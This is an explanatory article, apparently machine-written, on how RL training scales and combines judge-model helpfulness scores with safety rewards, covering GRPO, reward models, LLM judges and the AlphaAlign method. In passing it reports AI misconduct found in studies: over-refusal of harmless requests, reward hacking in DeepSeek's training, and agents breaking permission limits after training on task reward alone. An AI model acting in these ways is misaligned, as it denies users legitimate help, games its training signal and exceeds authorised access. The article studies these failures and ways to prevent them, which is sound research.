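# Normalised helpfulness rewards in reinforcement learning from model-judged response quality

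## Training a language model on helpfulness and safety at once

A normalised helpfulness reward is a training signal for language models. A judge model scores how helpful an answer is, and the training program rescales that score before combining it with a separate score for safety. The rescaling determines which answers training reinforces and how strongly. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a score that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt, which is one of several ways to rescale it.

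### The training loop

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that can already write fluent text. The model produces answers, a scorer rates them, and the training program makes the higher-rated ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far.

Each round of training begins with a batch of prompts. The policy samples several answers to each prompt, and the answers differ because sampling is random. Each answer is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 32 questions per step and 16 answers to each, or 512 answers in total, to train the reasoning model described in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Every answer then gets a reward. A simple program can score the answer to a maths problem by checking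 it against the known solution, but a cover letter has no known solution, so a judge model has to score it.

The training program turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer did than a baseline. The update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with positive advantages and lowers it for those with negative ones. The next round begins with the slightly altered policy. The loop never shows the policy an example of a good answer, so training can reinforce good answers only if the policy samples them.

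Two mechanisms keep the updates small. The first compares each token's probability under the new policy with its probability under the version that sampled the answer. Once the ratio of the two has moved past a set limit in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. With a limit of 20%, raising a token's probability from 0.10 improves the objective only up to 0.12 in that round.

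The second limit on the policy is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this training. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the two models' probabilities differ. It is used because rewards are imperfect, and an unconstrained policy may end up producing strange text that happens to score well. How strictly this limits the policy varies a lot. DeepSeek multiplied the penalty by only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so over a long run its model could move far from where it began.

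### Where the baseline comes from

DeepSeek trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes the baseline from the other answers in the group. For answer *i* with reward *r_i*, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where *G* is the number of answers in the group. This is group normalisation. Suppose a judge gives four cover letters the scores 5, 6, 6 and 9. The mean is 6.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. The update pushes hard towards the fourth letter and away from the first, and mildly away from the two sixes. A six might be a perfectly decent letter. It counts against the answer here only because of the company it keeps.

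The formula also discards the scale of the scores. Scores of 50, 60, 60 and 90 give the same advantages as scores of 7.0, 7.2, 7.2 and 7.8, even though in the second set the judge rated the letters almost equally.

When all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This matters for safety, where rewards are often just 0 or 1. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained models on harmful prompts with such a binary reward and found that half of the groups of eight answers were entirely unsafe. The advantages in those groups were all zero, just as they would have been for eight safe answers. If each answer is safe with probability *p*, a group of *G* answers is mixed, with both safe and unsafe answers, with probability 1 − *p*^G − (1 − *p*)^G. For a policy that answers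 a given prompt safely 1% of the time, only about one in thirteen groups of eight is mixed.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm, takes its baseline from a second network, a value function that predicts the reward still to come from the answer so far. The advantage measures how far the outcome is above or below that prediction. Four equally bad answers can therefore all get negative advantages under PPO, at least until the value function has learned to predict low rewards for that prompt. The second network is usually about as large as the policy, which adds to the memory and compute needed for training. Accurate prediction is also difficult, since a half-finished answer may give little indication of the final reward, especially when the model goes on to revise its reasoning.

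In DeepSeek's comparison on a set of maths problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close to it after tuning. DeepSeek invented GRPO, so the comparison was not independent. Elements of the two methods can also be combined, as when Zhang and colleagues ran PPO but used GRPO's group formula to rescale the helpfulness score.

### Why one reward is not enough

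Suppose helpfulness is the only reward, and a prompt asks for working instructions for a bomb. The policy samples one refusal and three answers of varying detail. A judge that scores only how well a response serves the request will rank the most detailed answer highest, and the update will make the policy more likely to produce answers like it.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) measured this problem in agents, using tasks that limited what the agent had permission to do. Before training, the model finished the task safely under restricted permission in 72.9% of attempts. After training on task reward alone, the figure was 25.0%. When the experimenters also subtracted a penalty from the reward for runs that broke the rules, it was 91.7%, and performance on authorised work also improved on the starting model. These tasks tested permission limits rather than responses to harmful requests, but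 the mechanism is the same, because a reward that omits a behaviour provides no incentive to preserve it.

A policy trained only on safety can learn to refuse every request, because a bare refusal is almost never harmful and so earns the full safety reward. Refusing a harmless request, such as one for a pancake recipe, is called over-refusal. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) add harmless prompts with their own helpfulness reward to safety training to keep the policy from learning to refuse everything.

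In an ablation on one model, Chen and colleagues removed the two parts of their method that protect harmless prompts and left the safety parts unchanged. The two parts were a reward that counts usefulness on those prompts and an extra KL penalty that applies only to them. Over-refusal was 14.4% without the two parts and 1.2% with them.

Developers can train a single judge on both helpfulness and safety, but the two aims then conflict within it. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found this conflict when it compared reward models, which are judges that learn from preference data to output a single number, trained on either aim or both. Models trained on helpfulness alone favoured cooperative answers. Those trained on harmlessness alone did better overall, except on tasks where a proper answer was preferable to a refusal. *DeepSeek-R1* used separate reward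 models for helpfulness and safety.

### Measuring both failures

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer. Lower is safer. Some test requests are blunt, while others are jailbreaks, which disguise the request to get past safety training. Four benchmarks matter most for what follows:

- HarmBench is a collection of harmful behaviours that testers often combine with automated attacks.
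- StrongREJECT is a set of harmful requests with its own automatic grader.
- XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.
- AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows general instructions.

An attack success rate means little without an over-refusal rate. As one baseline, Chen and colleagues tested a model trained on examples of direct refusal, without reinforcement learning. Its harmful response rate on StrongREJECT fell from 54.0% to 0.6%, but its refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose from 0.4% to 50.0%. Despite these refusals, it still gave harmful answers to 32.4% of HarmBench prompts.

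Large recent models still fail to fulfil some harmless requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, gives average rates of 88.9% for refusing harmful requests or steering away from them and 81.5% for complying with harmless ones.

### The scale problem

Adding a helpfulness reward to a safety reward can favour unsafe answers when helpfulness is scored on a larger scale. Suppose the helpfulness score runs from 0 to 10 and the safety score is 0 or 1. A safe, moderately useful answer to a risky question might score 5 + 1 = 6, while an unsafe but very useful answer scores 8 + 0 = 8.

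Safety can change which answer wins only when the unsafe answer leads by less than one point of helpfulness. If helpfulness scores were spread evenly and independently over the ten-point range, this would happen in just under 10% of pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. Real cases are probably worse, since a helpfulness judge will tend to score the unsafe answer higher on a harmful request. Group-normalising the sum afterwards does not help, because the division scales helpfulness and safety equally and leaves the order unchanged.

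Helpfulness and safety signals sometimes have different ranges. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a judge rates over-refusal on harmless prompts from 0 to 10, while the safety signal on harmful prompts is a probability from 0 to 1.

Other developers set the reward sizes by hand. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) assigns 1.5 to a safe answer to a harmful prompt. On prompts it classes as sensitive rather than harmful, a safe answer gets 0.5 and a compliant one gets 1.0. Rewarding compliance twice as much as safety on these prompts is a policy decision.

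### Two meanings of balance

Papers in this area talk about "balancing" helpfulness and safety, and they use the word for two different things.

One kind of trade-off between helpfulness and safety occurs within a single answer. For example, a reply to a question about mixing cleaning products can explain which combinations to avoid but leave out how to make toxic gas on purpose. Such a reply is partly a matter of helpfulness and partly of safety, and the reward has to set how much each counts relative to the other. OpenAI's safe-completions method handles the trade-off within individual answers.

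The other trade-off is between prompts. Each training prompt is labelled harmful or harmless, and the label determines which reward is used. *DeepSeek-R1* does this for general queries, each of which belongs to either the safety dataset or the helpfulness dataset and gets only the matching score. The two aims still conflict because both kinds of prompt update the same model weights, and an update that makes refusals more likely on one kind can make them more likely on the other. The mix of prompts therefore affects the balance between helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek had 66,000 helpfulness questions and 12,000 on harmlessness, and different proportions would have changed the model's weights differently even with the same reward formulas.

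Kim and Kumar observed this kind of interference while training a small model to explore harmful ideas in its reasoning but still give a safe final answer. In an early version, they gave the whole output one combined reward. On harmful prompts, the safety of the answers levelled off early while the reasoning kept getting more harmful. Meanwhile, answers to harmless prompts became less helpful, although those prompts had a separate reward for helpfulness alone. They attribute this to both kinds of prompt drawing on the same KL budget, the limited distance the policy can move from its reference. Their setup is unusual, but any method that trains one policy on both kinds of prompt also shares weights between them.

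*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) studies models that handle both images and text. Its reward adds weighted terms for the safety and helpfulness of each answer and subtracts a weighted penalty for refusing harmless prompts. When the safety and over-refusal weights were about equal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. Making the safety weight much larger fixed this.

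It is unclear how much helpfulness a developer must give up for safety, or the reverse. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found a strong negative correlation between the two across all its training configurations (R² = 0.77), and optimising for both at once only moved the agent along the same trend line. Yet the training data included models that scored highly on both, so better combinations were possible, but the training did not produce them.

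Chen and colleagues report a much better result with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 35.1% to 4.0%, while over-refusal on XSTest rose from 0.4% to 1.2%. That rise is only two more refusals among 250 harmless prompts, too few to show whether the safety gain made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests.

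## How a judge model scores helpfulness

Refusals are fairly easy to identify, but an answer's helpfulness score depends on the judge. Some developers train a reward model to score helpfulness. Others give a general language model a written rubric, or have a judge rank the answers in a group. The resulting scores mean different things, which affects how a developer can combine them with a safety reward.

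### Reward models trained on preferences

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, the raw score. They train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labelled.

The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a prediction of that label. For a prompt *x*, the probability that answer *y*₁ is better than answer *y*₂ is

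$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

where *r* is the raw score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard training loss, which for each pair is

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

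The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant *c* to both leaves it unchanged:

$$(r_{\text{rejected}} + c) - (r_{\text{chosen}} + c) = r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}$$

Adding the same constant to both scores in a pair doesn't change the loss. Scores of 2 and 1 give a loss of 0.31, and so do scores of 102 and 101. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a training pair respond to the same prompt. One network scores every prompt, so constants as large as 100 are unlikely in practice, but the training data doesn't determine them.

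The main reason to normalise helpfulness scores is that a reward model's scores can be shifted by a constant that depends on the prompt. A model might score most cover letters around 4 and most answers to tax questions around −1, even if the tax answers are just as good. Counting every score above 2 as helpful would then pass poor letters and fail good tax advice. Subtracting the mean score of a group of answers to the same prompt removes the constant.

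Dividing by the standard deviation is a separate choice, and it discards what the gaps between scores mean. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, whatever the prompt.

The gap between two answers' scores has no upper limit, because when the labels for some type of pair always agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Absolute to Relative* that the wide range of reward model scores makes advantages unstable in GRPO. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 30, group normalisation gives them advantages of −0.66, −0.58, −0.49 and +1.73, so the outlier leaves almost no difference between the other three.

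The preference labels can come from people or from a model. For *DeepSeek-R1*, the company prompted its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to generate pairs of answers, then had it compare each pair four times, with the answers in random order. The company averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. It also kept the chosen and rejected answers at comparable lengths across the dataset, because judges tend to favour longer answers. The reward model therefore learned DeepSeek-V3's preferences from 66,000 pairs in which those preferences were clear.

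DeepSeek trained its safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers individually labelled safe or unsafe. Each safety score has to predict a label by itself, so adding the same constant to every score would change the predictions. The safety and helpfulness scores don't need a common scale, because each general prompt gets only one of them. The helpfulness score is, however, added to two other rewards, one for correct format and one for the proportion of words in the target language. The language reward can't exceed 1, so its influence within a group depends on how far apart the helpfulness scores are.

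DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning. It had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises without the answers improving.

### Rubric ratings and expected scores

A general language model can act as a judge without further training. It receives the user's prompt, one answer and written instructions for rating the answer, for example on a scale from 1 to 10. The model then computes a probability for each possible next token, including the tokens for the ratings. The simplest way to get a score is to take the most likely rating.

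A more informative score is the expected rating, which weights each rating *k* by its probability *p*(*k*):

$$S = \frac{\sum_k k \, p(k)}{\sum_k p(k)}$$

The denominator corrects for the probability given to tokens other than ratings. Suppose a judge gives one cover letter a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely rating is 7 for both, but their expected ratings are 7.4 and 6.6.

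Ties like this are common. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had judges rate pairs of answers with a known winner on a nine-point scale. Using the most likely rating produced ties in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Using the expected rating instead raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama. It identified the winner in 72% of the tied pairs for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. A tie had counted as half right, so breaking the ties accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

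A finer scale doesn't reliably prevent ties. When the same experimenters moved from nine points to 99, the tie rate fell to 24% for Llama but rose to 20% for GPT-4o. Asking the judge to write an explanation first also reduced the benefit of expected ratings, because the judge then put most of its probability on one rating. These were 2024 models without the long reasoning training of current ones, so the effect of reasoning may be different now.

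Coarse ratings can also contradict the judge's own choices. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-70B's ratings with its choices when it saw both answers side by side. The two disagreed in 23.3% of pairs, including pairs where the ratings tied but the direct comparison had a winner. Using a 100-point scale with expected ratings reduced this to 14.9%.

When a judge's token probabilities are unavailable, a developer can estimate the same expected value by sampling several ratings for each answer and averaging them. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off. The judge rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 10 and had to rate the correct one above all the others. With one rating per answer, accuracy was 71.7% and the tie rate was 20.4%. Eight ratings per answer raised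 accuracy to 81.5% and cut the tie rate to 4.5%, at five times the cost, though three ratings gave most of the gain. A training step with 512 answers, like DeepSeek's, would need 4,096 ratings at eight per answer.

Whether this is worth doing depends on how close in quality the answers in a group are. If three answers score 7 and a fourth scores 8 by chance, group normalisation gives the fourth an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, so the update reinforces an answer that is no better than the rest.

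### Ranking the answers in a group

A judge can also read all the answers in a group together and output an order. In *Voting with the Graph* (2025), the reward for the answer at position *pos* in a group of *G* is

$$r = 1 - \frac{2 \cdot pos}{G - 1}$$

with positions counted from 0. Four answers get 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1. Niu and colleagues use a similar formula that runs from 1 down to 0.

Replacing scores with ranks requires no free constant and removes outliers. The answers above that scored 1, 2, 3 and 30 would have group-normalised advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, which clearly separates the lower three. However, scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give the same advantages, so ranking loses the information that one answer was far better.

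To produce the ranks, Niu and colleagues trained a model that takes several answers at once and ranks them. They tested it by using it to train a small model on writing tasks. Converting the scores of two existing reward models to ranks improved results in most areas of writing, and the ranking model did best in the majority of them. The ranking model reads a fixed number of answers at a time, so a larger group has to be split into subgroups, and the best answer in a weak subgroup gets the same initial rank as the best in a strong one. For maths problems, the method then re-sorts the whole group by correctness, but writing tasks such as cover letters have no correct answer to sort by.

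A judge model can also compare answers two at a time. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, using groups of four runs. A language model compared every pair of runs in a group, and each run earned 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, giving it a total reward between 0 and 3. Four runs need six comparisons, while a group of 16, the size DeepSeek used, would need 120.

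Pairwise verdicts don't always form a consistent order. A judge may choose A over B and B over C, but not A over C. In the *TrustJudge* experiments, 15.2% of the small sets of answers that Llama-3.1-70B judged contained such a contradiction, and most of these involved ties. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each answer has one win, so counting wins gives all three the same score.

Ranking a group of answers together may give steadier rewards than scoring each one separately. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) tested this by running each judging method four times on the same answers, eight for each of 500 prompts from multimodal reasoning tasks. The average variance of the reward was 0.026 with separate scores and 0.016 with joint ranking. The lower variance is evidence of consistency but not of accuracy, since a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

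A ranking also can't show that every answer in a group is bad. The best of four useless cover letters gets the top reward, and training makes the policy more likely to write letters like it. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026), which combines rankings from several judges, notes that such scores do not measure absolute success. Its training skips the ranking and the policy update when every answer in a group fails a hard check, but helpfulness rarely has such a check.

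### What the judge reads

The score also depends on which parts of the output the judge model evaluates. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving the user a final summary. The helpfulness reward model scores only the summary, because DeepSeek wanted to judge its usefulness to the user while interfering as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety reward model scores both, since harmful content can appear in either. The helpfulness score still affects the reasoning, because GRPO applies one advantage to every token of the output. Patterns of reasoning that tend to come before well-rated summaries become more likely, whether or not they improved those summaries.

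An agent's final message may omit important parts of what it did. The agent might refuse a malicious instruction immediately in one run, but follow it for several steps before stopping in another. Both runs can end in much the same state, so Agarwal and colleagues gave their judge the complete record of each.

Judges of other kinds of work need different evidence. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge of generated websites reads the user's request, the source code and a record of each site in use. It judges every pair twice, once in each order, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. The judges in *PrivacyAlign* (2026) assessed how agents handled private information. They disagreed substantially with each other until the experimenters also showed them human annotations of reference answers to the same prompt. This is hard to do for a large set of training prompts because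 each prompt would need its own annotations.

### What counts as helpful

According to Lail and Markham, a judge following the standard rating instructions for RewardBench 2 considers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. These criteria don't determine how to rate a refusal, and developers have taken different approaches.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, define a refusal as having no useful information. Their method chooses between finished answers and involves no training, but its score would work as a reward. They ask a model whether an answer responds well to the prompt, compare the probabilities of "YES" and "NO" to get a score, and subtract the score of a standard refusal to the same prompt. The result measures how much more helpful the answer is than a refusal. The subtraction also removes anything that shifts all the scores for a prompt equally.

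Training on user reactions can unintentionally lead to a similar result. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a user would react to a chatbot's message with a heart. The reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals, since users seldom react warmly to them. Filtering such cases out of the training data made little difference, so Meta relied on a separate safety reward to offset the bias. Meta also kept a separate helpfulness reward model, trained on expert annotators' preferences.

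Other judges can favour a good refusal. Agarwal and colleagues asked their judge to choose the safer and more appropriate of two runs, and a run that refused early could beat one that refused late or completed a harmful task. OpenAI's safe-completions method counts both direct help with the request and indirect help, such as a safe alternative.

The definition changes what the policy learns from the same responses. Suppose a prompt asks how to make a toxic gas, and the policy samples the four responses below. The scores are invented, and group normalisation converts them into advantages.

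| Response | Score if only serving the request counts | Advantage | Score if a good refusal counts | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1 | −1.34 | 4 | 0 |
| Refusal with safety advice | 4 | −0.45 | 9 | +1.62 |
| Partial instructions | 7 | +0.45 | 2 | −0.65 |
| Full instructions | 10 | +1.34 | 1 | −0.97 |

Under the narrower definition, the safety reward has to outweigh the helpfulness reward for giving the full instructions. Both rewards favour refusing under the broader definition, and the policy also learns to prefer the refusal with advice to the bare one. A 0-or-1 safety score would be the same for both refusals.

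The broader definition depends on the judge correctly identifying harmful requests. If the judge gives a high score to a polite refusal to provide a pancake recipe, the helpfulness reward will train the model to over-refuse. In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, the refusal rate on harmless tasks fell from 43% to 19% for Phi-4 after training but rose from 13% to 23% for a small Qwen3 model. Their method also added explicit safety checks and rewards for format and brevity, so the judge was not the only cause of these changes.

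### How often judges are right

In a 2025 paper, Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 judges on RewardBench 2. Most of its tests require the judge to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25% on them. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model prompted to rate or choose answers, with the reward model that had the highest average score in the paper.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
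|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Precise instructions | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| Mathematics | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Safety | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Staying on topic | 98.4% | 80.5% |
| Several valid answers | 81.2% | 81.1% |

Both judges did worst on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter *u*. The weakness persisted in 2026, when Lail and Markham found that GPT-5.4, rating each answer once, picked the answer that followed such instructions in only 34.0% of cases. With eight ratings per answer and an added instruction to check every constraint, it did so in 48.8%. Such a judge would give a policy little reliable reward for doing exactly what the user asked, which is a large part of being helpful. A program can check many of these constraints directly.

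In each test in the safety row, the correct answer is a refusal and the other three answers comply. A reward model that gets 96.7% of these tests right has already learned to score refusals above compliance on harmful prompts, so using it as a helpfulness judge alongside a separate safety reward counts safety twice.

These tests measure correctness, which is only part of what people find helpful. Wang, Zhang and Choi also compared judges with human votes on general chat questions, counting only the 1,132 of 1,814 answer pairs on which the voters were unanimous. GPT-4o chose the same answer as people in about 83% of these pairs when it rated answers separately, and in up to 87% when it compared them directly. The answers in a training group all come from the same policy and are probably closer in quality than the answers in these pairs, so agreement there is likely to be lower.

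Judges agree with people more often on narrower questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge decided whether a response broke a specific rule and agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade whether answers recalled a set of facts, and the model's grades matched human grades in 92.2% of cases.

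Open-ended quality is harder to score. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three models and three people score legal analyses of human rights cases. Each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with each other much more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). The paper concludes that the models followed a shared pattern of their own. That may be right, but the people agreed so little that their average is too noisy for any judge to match closely.

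People sometimes agree more closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 generated responses, and the average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.967. When people agree this closely and a judge model's ratings differ from theirs, the model is most likely wrong.

A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily train a better policy. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models and found that those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies of similar quality. In their experiments, a reward model's origin mattered more than its accuracy. Some of the highest-scoring models did little to improve the policy because they had started from a different version of the base model than the policy had. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests judges against individual users' preferences, compared its ranking of reward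 models with PPO results and found a rank correlation of 0.37. This was weak, though higher than the 0.03 and 0.14 of two other benchmarks.

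## Scoring each answer against others to the same prompt: the AlphaAlign reward

In AlphaAlign, a reward model scores eight answers to the same harmless prompt, and only answers that score above the group's average earn a helpfulness reward. Zhang and colleagues designed the method to need little supervision. Someone has to label each training prompt as harmful or harmless, but text matching and an existing reward model supply the rest of the training signal.

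### The template and the two checks

AlphaAlign puts every training prompt into a fixed template, with instructions to assess the question's safety inside one pair of tags and then write the answer inside another. If the model considers the question unsafe, it should give a stock refusal, "Sorry, I can't comply". Otherwise, it writes the answer the user will see. The template contains no safety policy, so the model has to rely on what it learned about harm in pretraining.

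The template improves safety even before training. The figures here come from a third-party summary of the version that Zhang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. On WildGuardTest, a set of ordinary and adversarial prompts, the base model Qwen2.5-3B responded safely 58.7% of the time when it answered directly and 68.4% of the time with the template. With 32 attempts at each prompt, the share of prompts with at least one safe response rose from 82.4% to 96.3% with the template, which gives training more safe responses to reinforce.

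Two simple programs then check each output. The format check looks for the two pairs of tags in the right order. It accepts any text between them, or none, so passing it doesn't show that the model reasoned about safety.

The refusal check searches the final answer for about 20 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "As an AI" and "I am not". According to Zhang and colleagues, any answer that begins with or contains one of them counts as a refusal. A cover letter with the sentence "I am not only a qualified accountant but also a keen teacher" would therefore count as a refusal. So would a response to a harmful request that opens with "I'm sorry you're having trouble with this" and then gives full instructions. Zhang and colleagues list string matching among the limitations of their method, but they don't report how often it misclassifies answers.

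### The safety reward

The safety reward combines the two checks. Correct format earns an amount *r_f* on any prompt. A refusal earns a further *r_a* if the prompt is harmful and loses *r_a* if it is harmless. An output in the correct format therefore gets one of four totals:

| Prompt label | Refusal | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | *r_f* + *r_a* | *r_f* |
| Harmless | *r_f* − *r_a* | *r_f* + helpfulness reward |

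The paper gives no values for *r_f* and *r_a*. This is a serious gap, because the helpfulness reward has a fixed typical size and *r_a* determines how much a correct decision to refuse or answer counts relative to it. Training with an *r_a* of 0.1 would produce a quite different model from training with an *r_a* of 10.

The model earns no helpfulness reward on harmful prompts. As long as the prompt labels are correct, this avoids the scale problem, in which a very useful but unsafe answer outscores a safe one. If a bomb-making request is mislabelled as harmless, the model loses *r_a* for refusing it, and the most detailed instructions will probably earn the largest helpfulness reward. Zhang and colleagues warn that mismatched labels could severely damage the model's defences, and recommend guard models (classifiers that detect harmful content) to keep the labels accurate.

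Even correct labels miss many differences between responses. On a harmful prompt, a bare refusal gets the same reward as a refusal with safety advice. A response that steers the user towards something safe without using any of the listed phrases gets no more reward than one that gives full instructions.

Sorting prompts under only two labels can be crude, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The prompt asks for "outrageous and humorous" ways to cheat in a fictional school competition, and tells the model to begin as if giving real instructions for cheating. A model trained with SCoT, a rival method that teaches safety reasoning from written examples, replied with a list of jokes, such as sending the answers by paper plane. The AlphaAlign model refused. Zhang and colleagues count SCoT's reply as a failure because the prompt is labelled unsafe, though many people would find the reply harmless.

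### The helpfulness reward

For harmless prompts, Zhang and colleagues use FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an existing reward model, to score the eight answers. It reads the final answers but not the safety reasoning. Group normalisation turns each raw score into a value *z*, which is positive for answers above the group's mean. The helpfulness reward is then

$$R_h = \begin{cases} \max(z, 0) & \text{if the answer is not a refusal} \\ 0 & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \end{cases}$$

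Replacing negative values with zero is called clipping. Because of the rule for refusals, a judge that scores polite refusals highly can't directly reward the policy for refusing a request for a pancake recipe. But a high score for the refusal would still raise the group's mean and shrink the rewards for the real answers.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a request for a cover letter and one of them is a refusal. The raw scores are −6 for the refusal and 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5 for the letters. The mean is 1 and the population standard deviation is 3. The best letter is 4 points above the mean, so its reward is 4/3, or about 1.33.

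| Answer's raw score | Reward with the refusal in the group | Reward with the refusal left out |
|---|---|---|
| −6 (refusal) | 0 | – |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (two letters) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (two letters) | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.98 |

The last column normalises the seven letters among themselves, which AlphaAlign does not do. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1.51.

### How a refusal changes the other rewards

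The refusal in this example pulls the mean down from 2 to 1, so two middling letters count as above average. It also doubles the standard deviation, so the best letter earns a third less than it would without the refusal. The policy therefore has less incentive to write an excellent letter and gets some reward for writing a mediocre one.

With more refusals, the reward depends less on quality. Suppose four of the eight answers are refusals scoring −6 and the other four score 1, 2, 2 and 3. The mean is −2 and the standard deviation is 4.03, so those four answers earn 0.74, 0.99, 0.99 and 1.24. Most of that reward is for not refusing, which the safety reward already covers through *r_a*.

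How much this matters depends on the prompt. If the policy refuses a prompt 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight answers will contain at least one refusal. Instruction-tuned models probably refuse ordinary writing requests much less often, so the effect should be largest on harmless prompts that look dangerous. Losing some detail about quality may be acceptable on those prompts, because the policy mainly has to learn to answer them. To avoid the overlap, developers could exclude refusals from the mean and standard deviation, since refusals get no helpfulness reward.

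### The largest possible reward

The helpfulness reward in a group of eight can't exceed the square root of 7, or 2.65. This is a derivation from the formula and not a result that Zhang and colleagues report. Suppose one answer is *d* points above the mean. The other seven must then be *d* points below it in total, and the standard deviation is smallest when they share this equally, at *d*/7 each. The variance is then

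$$\frac{1}{8}\left(d^2 + 7 \cdot \frac{d^2}{49}\right) = \frac{d^2}{7}$$

so the standard deviation is *d*/√7, and dividing *d* by it gives √7. For a group of *n* answers, the limit is √(*n* − 1).

The paper does not specify which standard deviation it uses, but the choice makes little practical difference. Some software divides the sum of the squared differences by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which would lower the limit to 2.47 and the best letter's reward from 1.33 to 1.25.

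The limit prevents a single unusually high score from producing an enormous reward. However, an answer reaches the limit whenever the other seven tie and it beats them by any amount. If seven letters score 3.00 and the eighth scores 3.01, the eighth earns 2.65. The letter that scored 5 in the earlier example earned only half as much, even though it was two points ahead of its closest rival.

The average helpfulness reward in a group is also always between 0.25 and 0.5, unless all the scores are equal or a refusal scores above the mean. This is because the eight *z* values add up to zero and their squares add up to 8, so the positive ones must add up to between 2 and 4. The range is the same whether the policy writes eight terrible letters or eight superb ones, so a developer can't use the helpfulness reward to tell whether the policy is becoming more helpful during training. They would need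 to track the raw scores or run a separate test.

### Small differences count as much as large ones

Group normalisation discards the scale of the scores, so dividing every gap in the cover-letter example by 100 would leave the rewards unchanged. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best letter's original 2-point lead over the second best means an 88% chance that it is the better of the two. Dividing by 100 reduces the lead to 0.02 points and the chance to 50.5%, but the best letter still earns twice as much as the second best, 1.33 against 0.67.

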